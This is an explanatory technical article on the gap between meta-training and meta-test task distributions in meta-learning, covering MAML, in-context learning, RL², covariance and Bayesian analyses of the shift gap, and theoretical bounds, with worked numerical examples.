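# The generalisation gap between meta-training and meta-test task distributions

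## Learning to learn, and why the choice of tasks matters

In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a system trains on many problems so that it can later learn a new one from a little data. Ordinary machine learning works on one problem at a time. A classifier trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs may tell the two apart almost perfectly, but its test score doesn't show whether it could tell cats from horses, as Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. A meta-learning system for animals would train on many such pairings, with perhaps ten photographs per species. Its designers would then give it a few labelled examples of a new pairing and test how well it could tell those two animals apart.

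Ordinary training fits a predictor to a set of examples, while meta-learning fits a learning procedure to a set of problems. A procedure that suits those problems very closely may suit others badly. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which the system learns faster at test time but needs more data during training and is less general afterwards. The generalisation gap between meta-training and meta-test task distributions concerns this loss of generality. It is how much worse (or occasionally better) the system does when the new problems come from a different source than the old ones.

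### The inner loop and the outer loop

Researchers call each learning problem a task, and they describe training as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system adapts to a few examples from one task, the support set, and then makes predictions on new examples from the same task, the query set. The outer loop runs across tasks and adjusts the meta-parameters θ, which determine how the system adapts, to reduce the average prediction error on the query sets.

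The query examples must not appear in the support set. If the outer loop scored the system on the support set, it would favour a θ that makes memorising those examples easy, which would not help with new ones. Each task therefore serves as one training example, and meta-training reduces the error on the query examples, which would count as test error in ordinary training.

After meta-training, the outer loop stops. On a new task, θ provides only the starting point or the procedure for adaptation, and the inner loop must do the rest with the few examples in the support set. Anything meta-training has encoded in θ about the training tasks carries over to the new task, whether or not it helps.

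### One training step in three kinds of system

The simplest thing to learn across tasks is a good starting point for training. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method that does this, in which θ is the set of initial weights of a neural network. Their first test problem was fitting sine waves. Each task is one wave, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the network must predict the wave's height at any point between −5 and 5.

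A training step begins with a batch of waves. For each wave i the program samples ten points as the support set, measures the network's error on them, and takes one step of gradient descent, which moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set of wave i)

Here L is the mean squared error and α, the size of the step, is 0.01. The program then samples new points from the same wave and measures the error of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on those. That completes the inner loop. The outer loop adds up the query errors over the batch and changes the original weights:

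θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; query set of wave i)

The second gradient is taken with respect to the starting weights θ, not the adapted weights θᵢ′. It measures how a small change in the starting weights would alter the error after adaptation, so the outer loop can arrive at starting weights that fit no wave, provided that one step from them fits any wave fairly well. Calculating this gradient exactly requires second derivatives, because the adapted weights themselves depend on a gradient. When Finn and colleagues left the second derivatives out, accuracy on a standard image benchmark with one example per class fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%.

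The sine-wave experiment shows that θ can hold knowledge of what the training tasks have in common. After training, the network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it drew the other half roughly correctly. The points alone don't show that the curve repeats, so the network must have learned this from the training tasks. Finn and colleagues also trained a second network in the ordinary way on all the waves at once, and it adapted badly. Such a network has no information about which wave it is being given, so it can do little better than predict the average of all of them.

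MAML adapts by changing weights, but a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can adapt with its weights fixed by processing examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, then another French word, supplies the English. Such a model wasn't trained on a defined list of tasks, so it is hard to tell which tasks are new to it. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they had defined themselves.

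Their basic task is a linear function of 20 variables, f(x) = w·x, defined by a list of 20 weights, w. To build each training sequence, the program draws w at random from a normal distribution and a series of inputs from another, computes the outputs, and arranges everything as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on. The transformer predicts each output from the current input and the pairs before it. Those earlier pairs thus serve as a support set, with the current input as the query, so one sequence trains the transformer on support sets of many sizes. In each of 500,000 training steps, the program averages the squared errors over 64 such sequences and updates the transformer's weights, which are θ here. These updates form the outer loop. The inner loop is just the network's computation as it passes over the sequence.

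On functions not seen in training, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, reaches zero error after 20. Garg and colleagues also checked whether memorisation could explain the result. The transformer had trained on 32 million different functions, but using the closest of these to the new function would still leave an error of about 0.2. So the transformer had learned something that works like a regression method, at least for functions and inputs of the kind it trained on.

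In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It acts in an environment and has to find a way of acting that earns more reward. Each task is an environment with its own rules for what each action does and what reward it earns. The survey by Beck and colleagues gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, the pots may be in any cupboard, and a robot that learned each kitchen from scratch would waste time and break things.

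In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Each round of training, called a trial, starts by drawing a random environment, such as a maze with a hidden target, and the agent plays several episodes in it. At every step the agent receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. Its internal state carries over between episodes in the same maze but not to the next maze. The changes in this state are the inner loop. The outer loop is an ordinary, slow reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over the trial. Because that total includes every episode, the agent earns more by using the first episode to search and then walking straight to the target in later ones.

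The agent gathers its own support set, so a poor search leaves it with poor data to adapt to. This makes the setting harder than the sine waves, as does the outer loop. Duan and colleagues tested agents on slot-machine problems, where the agent must find which of several arms pays best. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained agent earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for a strong hand-designed method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the hand-designed method after training to imitate it, so the shortfall probably came from the slow algorithm in the outer loop. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems throughout, so a disappointing score on new tasks does not prove that the tasks have shifted.

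The three systems differ in how much of the adaptation procedure they learn. MAML's inner loop is still gradient descent, and Beck and colleagues note that, under certain conditions and with enough data, it can keep improving on any task, including one unlike anything in training. An RL² agent learns the entire procedure, so it can approach the best possible behaviour for the training distribution, but the procedure is not guaranteed to work on tasks outside that distribution.

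### One shared source of tasks

The usual explanation of why training on some tasks should help with others goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). Baxter starts from the standard view of a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. In the task of recognising Mary's face, the distribution produces photographs of faces, each labelled by whether it shows Mary. Any set of photographs is a sample from this distribution, so a support set and a query set can differ and still belong to the same task.

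Baxter then goes up a level. The learner lives in an environment of related tasks, and the environment is itself a probability distribution, this time over tasks. In a face-recognition environment most of the probability sits on tasks like Mary's, one for each person. Sampling has two stages: draw some tasks from the environment, then draw some examples from each. (Baxter uses the letter P for a single task and Q for the environment. Here P is the distribution that supplies the training tasks and Q the one that supplies the test tasks.)

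In this model, the learner uses the sampled tasks to choose its bias, meaning the set of candidate solutions it considers for a new task. Baxter proved that a bias that works well on enough training tasks, with enough examples of each, will probably also work well on new tasks from the same environment. In a practical example, Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

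The most important condition is that the tasks come "from the same environment". Baxter's example of a useful bias is a first processing step that straightens slightly rotated letters. This step helps with every task of the form "is this an A?", but it would remove the information needed to measure how far a letter leans.

Another weakness of the theory is that its guarantee covers only the average loss over tasks. Baxter notes that this does not rule out very bad results on some tasks. It only limits how common they are. If the average loss is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, at most a tenth of tasks drawn from P can have a loss of 0.5 or more. But suppose a tenth of tasks do have a loss that high, and the system is then used where most tasks are of that kind. Its average loss could be up to ten times higher, even though every task it meets could also have appeared in training.

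### When the test tasks come from elsewhere

The shared environment is an assumption that people who build these systems often cannot enforce. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, give the example of a personalised health application. Each user is a task, because each body responds differently, and the application adapts to a user from a few readings. Its makers meta-train it on the users they have, then release it to another population, where health profiles that were common in training may be rare, and vice versa.

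Something similar already happens in medical research, where the tasks with plenty of data are seldom the ones that matter. *MetaComb*, a 2026 paper on predicting how cancer cells respond to drug combinations, describes a model meta-trained on laboratory cell lines and then adapted to blood samples from three leukaemia patients, with half of each patient's data as the support set and half as the query set. The test tasks therefore come from a different source than the training tasks, which used cells grown for years in a dish. Three patients are also far too few to estimate the model's average performance across all the patients it might be used for.

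Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. TabPFN, a transformer for making predictions from small tables of data, learns in context much as Garg's networks do. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes the current version, which was trained on a large collection of artificial tables. Users then apply it to real tables from places such as hospitals, factories and banks. The approach relies on the artificial tables being varied enough to cover what real ones look like. Baxter's theorem doesn't address whether this works, so it has to be tested by experiment.

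In meta-learning, the test task is nearly always new, even when the task distribution has not changed. In the sine-wave problem, amplitude and phase vary continuously, so a test wave will almost never match a training wave exactly, but a new wave of amplitude 2.7 still comes from P. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, noting that most theory of in-context learning considers unseen tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and so does not address a change of distribution.

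That change can take several forms. The test tasks may be ones that P could never produce, such as a wave of amplitude 8. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) reserves the term "out-of-distribution" for such tasks, which have zero probability in training and a positive probability at test. This definition is clear but narrow. If every test wave has an amplitude between 4 and 5, each could have appeared in training, but the test distribution still differs from P. The health application is mostly an example of this second kind of change. The inputs can also change. A task is a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, so a linear function with the same weights w becomes a different task if its inputs are three times as large.

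Inspecting one task therefore cannot settle the matter, since a wave of amplitude 4.5 might have come from either source. The answer depends on how the test tasks were chosen, and a small decision about which tasks to hold back can change what an experiment measures. For their tests on handwritten characters, Finn and colleagues picked 1,200 of 1,623 characters at random for training, ignoring which alphabet each belonged to, and kept the rest for testing, so both groups came from one pool. Had they held back whole alphabets, the experiment would have tested generalisation to unfamiliar writing systems as well as unfamiliar characters. Several common image benchmarks divide their classes in a way that breaks Baxter's assumption, though papers that use them often describe the test tasks as coming from the training distribution.

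## How the gap is defined

The gap is a difference between two averages, so it can't be measured on a single task. Each average is taken over random draws of the task, the support set the system adapts on, and the new example it then has to predict.

### Averages over tasks, support sets and new examples

Take fixed meta-parameters θ and one task τ. Let ℓ(θ; S, z) be the loss on a new example z after the system has adapted to a support set S of n examples. Averaging over the support sets and new examples that τ can produce gives the per-task loss:

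L(θ, τ) = E_{S∼τ} E_{z∼τ} [ ℓ(θ; S, z) ]

E stands for an average, and S∼τ means that S comes from τ. The two expected adaptation losses add an outer average over tasks:

R_P(θ) = E_{τ∼P} E_{S∼τ} E_{z∼τ} [ ℓ(θ; S, z) ]

R_Q(θ) = E_{τ∼Q} E_{S∼τ} E_{z∼τ} [ ℓ(θ; S, z) ]

The two lines differ only in the outermost average. Since θ and n are the same in both, the system has the same loss on any given task, and R_Q can differ from R_P only because tasks occur with different probabilities. The definition needs one change for reinforcement learning, where the agent gathers its own support set, so the distribution of S depends on θ as well as on τ, as Liu (2026) points out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

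Outside artificial problems nobody knows P or Q. What designers can calculate is R̂(θ), the average query loss over the N tasks in the training set. Four quantities follow:

sampling gap = R_P(θ) − R̂(θ)

shift gap = R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ)

total gap = R_Q(θ) − R̂(θ) = sampling gap + shift gap

excess loss under Q = R_Q(θ) − (the lowest R_Q that any permitted θ could reach)

Suppose there are only two tasks, and the system's loss after adaptation is 0.1 on task A and 0.5 on task B. Task A is drawn with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 at test. Then R_P = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, R_Q = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the shift gap is 0.16. If the training set holds ten tasks, there is a 35% chance that all ten are copies of A. In that case R̂ is about 0.1, the sampling gap is 0.04 and the total gap is 0.20. More draws from P would bring the sampling gap towards zero, but the shift gap would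 stay at 0.16 unless they also changed θ.

The sampling gap depends on how a method uses each task's data. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, distinguish between methods that use separate support and query sets and methods that adapt and score on the same examples. With separate sets and a given θ, the query loss is right on average for its task, so R̂ is misleading only because N tasks cannot represent all of P. Reusing the examples adds a second error within each task. In a coin-prediction problem that Jose and Simeone solved exactly, the average sampling gap with separate sets falls in proportion to 1/N. The definition of the shift gap does not include the number of training tasks.

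Names and signs vary between papers. Jose and colleagues call the total gap the "transfer meta-generalization gap". They have no name for the shift gap alone, because the corresponding term in their analysis combines the change of distribution with the effect of having too few tasks. Jose and colleagues subtract the training loss from the test loss, while Liu subtracts the test loss from the training loss, so in the two-task example they would report +0.20 and −0.20 respectively. Liu's order suits reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward and a positive difference means the agent receives less reward at test. The order is easy to misread when applied to losses, especially because Liu's definition for ordinary supervised learning, a page earlier, puts the test loss first.

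| Quantity | Formula | Jose and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling gap | R_P − R̂ | meta-generalization gap | −gen_id |
| Shift gap | R_Q − R_P | no separate name | gen_id − gen_ood |
| Total gap | R_Q − R̂ | transfer meta-generalization gap | −gen_ood |
| Excess loss under Q | R_Q − lowest R_Q | transfer excess meta-risk | "suboptimality gap", a related quantity |

The match is imperfect because both papers average these quantities over random training sets and calculate R̂ by adapting and scoring on the same examples. Jose and colleagues also let the training set include some tasks from Q.

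### An exact formula for the shift gap

Suppose that P covers Q, meaning that P can produce every task that Q can. Write p(τ) and q(τ) for a task's probability under each, and r(τ) = q(τ)/p(τ) for their ratio, which is above 1 for tasks that become more common at test. Weighting each training task by r turns an average over P into an average over Q:

R_Q(θ) = E_P[ r(τ) L(θ, τ) ]

The ratio itself averages to 1 under P, since multiplying q/p by p and adding up gives the total probability under Q. So R_P(θ) equals E_P[r] × E_P[L], and subtracting gives

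R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ) = E_P[r L] − E_P[r] E_P[L] = Cov_P( q/p, L )

The shift gap equals the covariance, over training tasks, between a task's loss and the ratio of its meta-test probability to its meta-training probability. In the two-task example, the ratio is 0.556 for A and 5 for B. These ratios deviate from their mean of 1 by −0.444 and 4, and the losses deviate from their mean of 0.14 by −0.04 and 0.36. The covariance is 0.9 × (−0.444) × (−0.04) + 0.1 × 4 × 0.36 = 0.016 + 0.144 = 0.16, as before.

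A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here 1 × 1.33 × 0.12. The gap is zero if any of these factors is zero. Even a drastic change in the task distribution therefore does not worsen average performance when the system does equally well on every task, or when the tasks that become more common are no harder on average than the rest. The gap is negative if Q gives more weight to tasks on which the system does well. For instance, it is 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 when task A is the only test task.

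The shift gap can also shrink because a system does worse under P. A system with a loss of 0.3 on both tasks has no shift gap, but its loss under Q is the same as the original system's and its loss under P is more than twice as high. Ranking the two systems by their gaps would therefore favour the worse one.

Tasks outside P need a term of their own. Let ε be the probability that Q produces a task which P never could. Write Q_in for the distribution of the remaining test tasks and R_out for the average loss on the outside ones. Then

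R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ) = (1 − ε) Cov_P( q_in/p, L ) + ε ( R_out − R_P(θ) )

If a fifth of the test tasks are of a new type C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the gap is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × (L_C − 0.14), where L_C is the loss on C. The gap is 0.28 if L_C is 0.9 and 0.12 if L_C is 0.1. Tasks drawn from P, however many, don't directly measure L_C, so any estimate of it has to rest on an assumption about how C resembles A and B.

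The calculation determines which distribution must cover the other. The upper bounds of Jose and colleagues use the ratio p/q instead of q/p, so they require Q to cover P, the reverse of the condition here. They therefore don't apply to the common plan of training on a broad range of tasks and deploying on a few of them. Liu treats this case separately, but the covariance formula already includes it. The ratio q/p is zero for every training task not used in deployment, and the gap is the average loss on the deployment tasks minus the average loss on all the training tasks.

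### A system with one learned number

In the two-task example the losses were simply given. A second example starts one step earlier, with the training. Each task is an unknown number w, and the support set is n measurements of it, each with random noise of variance 1. The system takes the mean of the measurements, multiplies it by a, and outputs the result as its estimate of w. The loss is the squared error, and the single number a is the whole of θ. (Scoring the output against a fresh noisy measurement instead of w itself would add 1 to every loss and leave the shift gap and the excess loss unchanged.)

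The output misses w for two reasons. Multiplying by a shrinks it, an error of (1 − a)w, and a share of the noise gets through. Squaring and averaging gives

L(a, w) = (1 − a)² w² + a²/n

R_P(a) = (1 − a)² E_P[w²] + a²/n

Let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that E_P[w²] = 1, and let n = 1. Training then minimises (1 − a)² + a², which gives a = 1/2 and R_P = 0.5. Halving the measurement makes sense because numbers from P are usually close to zero, so a large reading is probably partly due to noise.

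Suppose the test tasks have mean 3 and the same variance. The average of w² is then 1 + 9 = 10, so R_Q = 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 = 2.75 and the shift gap is 2.25. The system typically measures a value near 3 and outputs a value near 1.5.

More measurements greatly reduce the gap if the system also trains with them. When training and test both use n measurements, the best choice is a = n/(n + 1) and the gap is 9/(n + 1)². With ten measurements, a is 10/11, R_P is 0.091, R_Q is 0.165 and the gap is about 0.074. If the system trains on single measurements and receives ten only at test, it still multiplies their average by 1/2, and the gap is still exactly 2.25, because the extra data average out the noise but don't change the shrinkage. Adaptation data can correct what a system learned from P only if the learned rule gives the data more weight as they accumulate.

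A different Q can make the gap negative. If the test numbers have mean 0 and variance 0.1, with n = 1 again, then R_Q = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.275, which is below the 0.5 in training. But a = 1/2 is a poor choice for this Q, because the numbers lie so close to zero that a measurement is mostly noise. The best a is 1/11, which gives a loss of about 0.091.

| Tasks at test (n = 1, a = 1/2) | Loss | Shift gap | Lowest loss with any a | Excess loss |
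|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: mean 0, variance 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q: mean 3, variance 1 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.909 | 1.841 |
| Q: mean 0, variance 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.225 | 0.091 | 0.184 |

The last two columns split the gap into difficulty, which is the change in the lowest reachable loss, and misfit, which is the excess loss because the learned rule fits the tasks badly. (The excess loss under P is zero here; otherwise it would have to be subtracted from the misfit.) For the tasks with mean 3, difficulty contributes 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409 and misfit 1.841. For the tasks with variance 0.1, difficulty contributes −0.409 and misfit 0.184, so the gap is negative, and a researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that this shift did no harm.

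The split depends on which θ the designers permit. If the system could also add a learned constant to its output, training under P would set the constant to zero and leave the predictions unchanged. Under the Q with mean 3, however, the right constant would lower the loss to 0.5, so the excess loss would rise from 1.841 to 2.25 and the whole gap would become misfit. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, avoid this dependence by comparing a model with the best rule of any kind. With squared error, they split the expected loss exactly into a "Bayes gap", the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the best possible one, and a "posterior variance", the uncertainty that remains for any predictor with the same data. For the Q with mean 3, these are 2.25 and 0.5. Only a larger support set reduces the posterior variance.

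Differences in task difficulty can account for a good part of a published gap. In an experiment by Jose and colleagues, each task is a biased coin and the system predicts the next flip, again with squared error. The probability of heads averages 1/6 over the training distribution and 4/9 over the test distribution. The total gap did not vanish even with many tasks and many flips per coin, which Jose and colleagues attributed to the change of distribution. But a nearly fair coin is harder to predict than a lopsided one. Even a predictor that knew each coin's exact probability would have an average loss of 0.125 on the training coins and 0.222 on the test coins. The training loss gave 48% of its weight to training coins and the rest to test coins, so this difference alone adds about 0.047 to the gap. The system also gave each coin's observed flips a fixed weight of 0.55 and learned only the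 value towards which to pull the estimate, so no number of flips could bring the prediction all the way to the coin's true probability.

### The training distribution as a prior

The rule a = n/(n + 1) is standard in statistics. Suppose a statistician believes, before measuring anything, that w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After n measurements, the statistician should estimate w as n/(n + 1) times the mean of the measurements. This treats the initial belief, called the prior, as one extra measurement of zero. Meta-training arrived at the same rule without having this prior programmed in, by searching for the value of a that works best on tasks from P.

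Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why this happens in general for systems that predict sequences. The outer loop adjusts θ to give the actual next symbol in each training sequence a higher probability. The average loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is lowest when the system predicts exactly as a mixture of all the training tasks would. Predicting from the mixture means averaging the predictions of the individual tasks, and Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

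P(τ | data) ∝ P(data | τ) × P(τ)

A task's posterior probability, its probability given the data, is proportional to how well it explains the data multiplied by its probability under the training distribution P. A fully trained network with enough capacity therefore behaves as if it started from P and updated on the support set. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found this behaviour in agents trained on prediction and slot-machine problems.

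Genewein and colleagues use coins as their test case. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely in training, the best prediction for the probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, this prediction starts at 0.5 and typically falls to 0.25 after ten flips and 0.206 after a hundred, as the prior's influence fades.

Even a strong prior against the right task can fade quickly. Suppose 99% of training tasks use a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other 1% use a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The test coin is the rare one. Each tail multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and each head divides them by four. Ten typical flips, with eight tails and two heads, therefore multiply the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096, raising them from 1:99 to about 41:1. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a similar general result for training on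 several families of tasks. Under their assumptions, the extra error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but starts higher if the family was rare in training.

If a task has zero probability under P, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. An ideal Bayesian predictor trained only on coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.8 would settle on 0.5 when given a coin with a bias of 0.2. Genewein and colleagues count a task as substantially new only if it calls for behaviour unlike that of any training task. If all biases were equally likely in training, a bias of exactly 0.2 wouldn't count as substantially new, even if it never came up.

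A prior can cover every task in Q and still be a poor one. Suppose Q contains two coins in equal numbers, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The predictor trained on all biases covers both. After six heads in ten flips, it gives another head a probability of 0.58, while a predictor trained on only these two coins would give 0.76. Genewein and colleagues found that they could not fix this by tuning a prefix, an extra stretch of input placed before the flips. A prefix can steer the predictor towards one coin, but not towards a mixture of two. The support set has the same limitation. It carries information only about the present task, not about which other tasks Q contains, so the system starts again from P on the next task.

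The evidence for this reading is incomplete, because a near-optimal loss under P shows only that a network agrees with the Bayesian rule on the kind of data that P usually produces. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) make this point against earlier work in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*. Their transformers came close to the optimal loss on tasks from P, but did not necessarily act as Bayesian predictors once the tasks had changed. P is best read as the prior of an ideal system, and experiments are needed to find out whether a real network applies that prior to unfamiliar tasks.

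### What can differ between training and test

If only the frequencies of tasks change, the covariance formula applies in full. If the ratio q/p is known, one can then estimate R_Q from held-out training tasks alone by weighting each task's loss by its ratio. The estimate may be unreliable. In the two-task example, each B has a weight of five, and a sample of twenty training tasks contains only two Bs on average.

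The method fails for tasks outside P, but not for tasks in P that were not sampled in training. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) drew 1,000 training tasks and 25,000 test tasks from the same distribution, P, with each task defined by a pair of shoe attributes. Sixteen of the test pairs never appeared in training, but they still belonged to P.

The data inside a task can change while the relation to be learned stays the same. Formally this is a new task, but it causes trouble in a different way. Let each task be a line through the origin, y = wx plus noise of variance 1, with w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The support set is a single point, and in training every input is 1 or −1. Consider three rules for estimating the slope w:

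xy/2  y/(2x)  xy/(1 + x²)

The three rules are identical on the training inputs. Each has the lowest possible loss, 0.5, measured as the squared error in the predicted height of the line, so training loss gives no basis for preferring one. When all inputs are tripled, the loss is 130.5 for xy/2, 2.5 for the middle rule, and 0.9 for the last, which is the Bayesian rule.

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls this "covariate shift over prompts", because different prompts become common while the right answer to any given prompt stays the same. Moving the mean of w from 0 to 3 does change the best estimate from the same data, so a change in task frequencies can make even a perfectly trained rule wrong. When only the inputs change, the ideal rule remains correct, but training may not have singled it out. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*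 (2023) shows this failure in a simplified one-layer transformer, whose learned rule multiplies inputs by outputs and then by a constant fixed in training, as xy/2 does. The model copes with several other changes but fails when the inputs in the prompt come from a new distribution. Wakayama and Suzuki likewise assign the penalty for changed inputs to the Bayes gap. In the example above, the posterior variance also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9, but no choice of model could prevent that.

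In reinforcement learning, the corresponding changes affect where an episode starts, what each action does and what reward it earns. Liu's analysis has a separate term for each change.

So far the support set and the new example have always come from the same task. Setlur and colleagues define a task more loosely, as a distribution over pairs of support and query sets, so the two sets in a pair can be generated differently. Suppose the system with one learned number measures w but has to predict a different number, w′, which has the same mean and variance as w and a correlation of ρ with it. Its loss after n measurements is 1 + a(1 − 2ρ), where a = n/(n + 1). More measurements bring a closer to 1, which lowers the loss if ρ is above one half and raises it if ρ is below. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) reports the same reversal in transformers trained on linear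 regression with 32 inputs. Under concept shift, inputs and outputs are related differently in the data a system learns from and the data it must predict. As this shift became more severe, a longer context stopped improving the predictions and began to worsen them.

The size of the support set can also change while the task distribution stays the same, so P and Q are identical and the shift gap is zero. The system may still be poorly adjusted to the new size. With a = 1/2, using ten measurements instead of one lowers the loss under P from 0.5 to 0.275. The excess loss rises from zero to 0.184, because a system trained on ten measurements would reach a loss of 0.091. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* therefore distinguishes the number of examples per prompt in training, N, from the number at test, M, and its definition of in-context learning allows for an error that remains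 however large M becomes. For the system with a = 1/2, that error is 0.25 under P and 2.5 under the Q with mean 3. Both errors approach zero if N is also increased and the system is retrained.

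## Mathematical bounds on the gap

The covariance formula gives the shift gap exactly, but using it requires the system's loss on every task and each task's probability under both P and Q. An upper bound, a value the gap can't exceed, requires less information. It is calculated from quantities such as the number of training tasks or the distance between P and Q, and it holds for every system that meets the theorem's assumptions. Except in reinforcement learning, losses in this section are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. The gap then can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning it gives no new information about the gap.

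### New tasks from the training distribution

If Q equals P, only the sampling gap remains. Jose and Simeone bounded it by measuring how much the meta-parameters depend on each training task, and Jose and colleagues recover their result as a special case. On average over training sets, the gap is at most

(1/N) Σᵢ √( I(θ; Zᵢ) / 2 ) + E_τ[ (1/n) Σⱼ √( I(W; zⱼ | τ) / 2 ) ]

Zᵢ is the data from training task i, W stands for the parameters after adaptation to a task, and zⱼ is one of the n examples used for that adaptation. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The first term comes from having finitely many tasks. The second, which applies to methods that adapt and score on the same examples, comes from having finitely many examples per task.

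Suppose meta-training picks θ from 1,000 candidates. The choice can contain at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the training data. Because the tasks are independent, the amounts of information it contains about each task add up to no more than this total. The first term is then at most √(6.9/(2N)) for N training tasks, which is 0.19 for 100 tasks and 0.019 for 10,000.

Another approach is to ask how far θ would move if a few training examples were replaced. If it would hardly move, it can't be closely fitted to those examples. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021) apply this idea in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* to MAML with one gradient step on K examples. They assume a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and count replacing K examples as one change because each adaptation step uses K examples together. If the test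 task is one of the N training tasks with fresh data, the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/(Nn). An earlier stability analysis reached only 1/N.

The guaranteed rates for transformers are much slower. Liu and colleagues bound the excess loss of an in-context predictor, up to constant factors, by

N^(−1/s) + n^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/n

for N training tasks, n examples from each, and k examples at test. Here d is the number of input and output coordinates together, and s, which must exceed 2, measures how many dimensions the task distribution fills. If s is 10, halving the first term takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many tasks. With 20 inputs and one output, halving the third takes about two million times as many examples in the support set.

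Real transformers can do far better than this bound suggests. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, which had these dimensions, going from 20 to 40 examples cut the error by a factor of about 30, while k^(−1/21) falls by only 3%. (Their normally distributed inputs are unbounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.) The bound must hold for every task distribution that meets its assumptions, including ones much less regular than linear functions. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, Liu and colleagues can replace d with that surface's dimension.

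These results limit how badly a system can do, whereas *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) limits how well the best possible method can do. The paper considers J tasks, each with a parameter to estimate. The parameters of any two tasks lie at least 2δ apart, but their data are similar, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most c bits per example. The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it indicates how strongly a typical draw from p favours p over q as its source.

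The learner trains on N of the J tasks, with as much data from each as it likes, and then receives k examples from a task it has not seen. With squared error, no method can guarantee an error below

δ² × [ log₂(J − N) − kc − 1 ] / log₂ J

The proof reduces estimating the new task's parameter to identifying the task. An estimate within δ of the truth would reveal which task it was, because no other task's parameter lies that close. Even a learner that knows the training tasks perfectly knows only that the new task is one of the other J − N, and k examples supply at most kc bits for choosing among them. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a minimum probability of choosing the wrong task, based on how many more bits the learner would need.

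With J = 1,024 tasks, 512 of them in training, ten examples of the new task and c = 0.1, the lower bound on the error is (9 − 1 − 1)/10 × δ² = 0.7δ². Training on 1,000 of the tasks reduces it to about 0.26δ². With 80 examples of the new task, the bound drops to zero even when training covers only half the tasks. Lucas and colleagues say in their introduction that even "infinite training tasks" can't bring the error to zero, but the theorem applies only when at least two tasks are left out of training and there are few examples of the new task. Under those conditions, unlimited data from the training tasks doesn't make up for the missing data from the new one. In a companion bound, one example from the new task reduces the bound as much as J − 1 examples from the training tasks, or 1,023 in this case.

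### Total variation distance

When Q differs from P, the simplest ceiling on the shift gap is a product:

|R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ)| ≤ TV(P, Q) × (highest task loss − lowest task loss)

The total variation distance TV is the share of probability that has to move from some tasks to others to turn P into Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no task in common. The bound holds because, at worst, all the probability that moves goes from the task with the lowest loss to the task with the highest.

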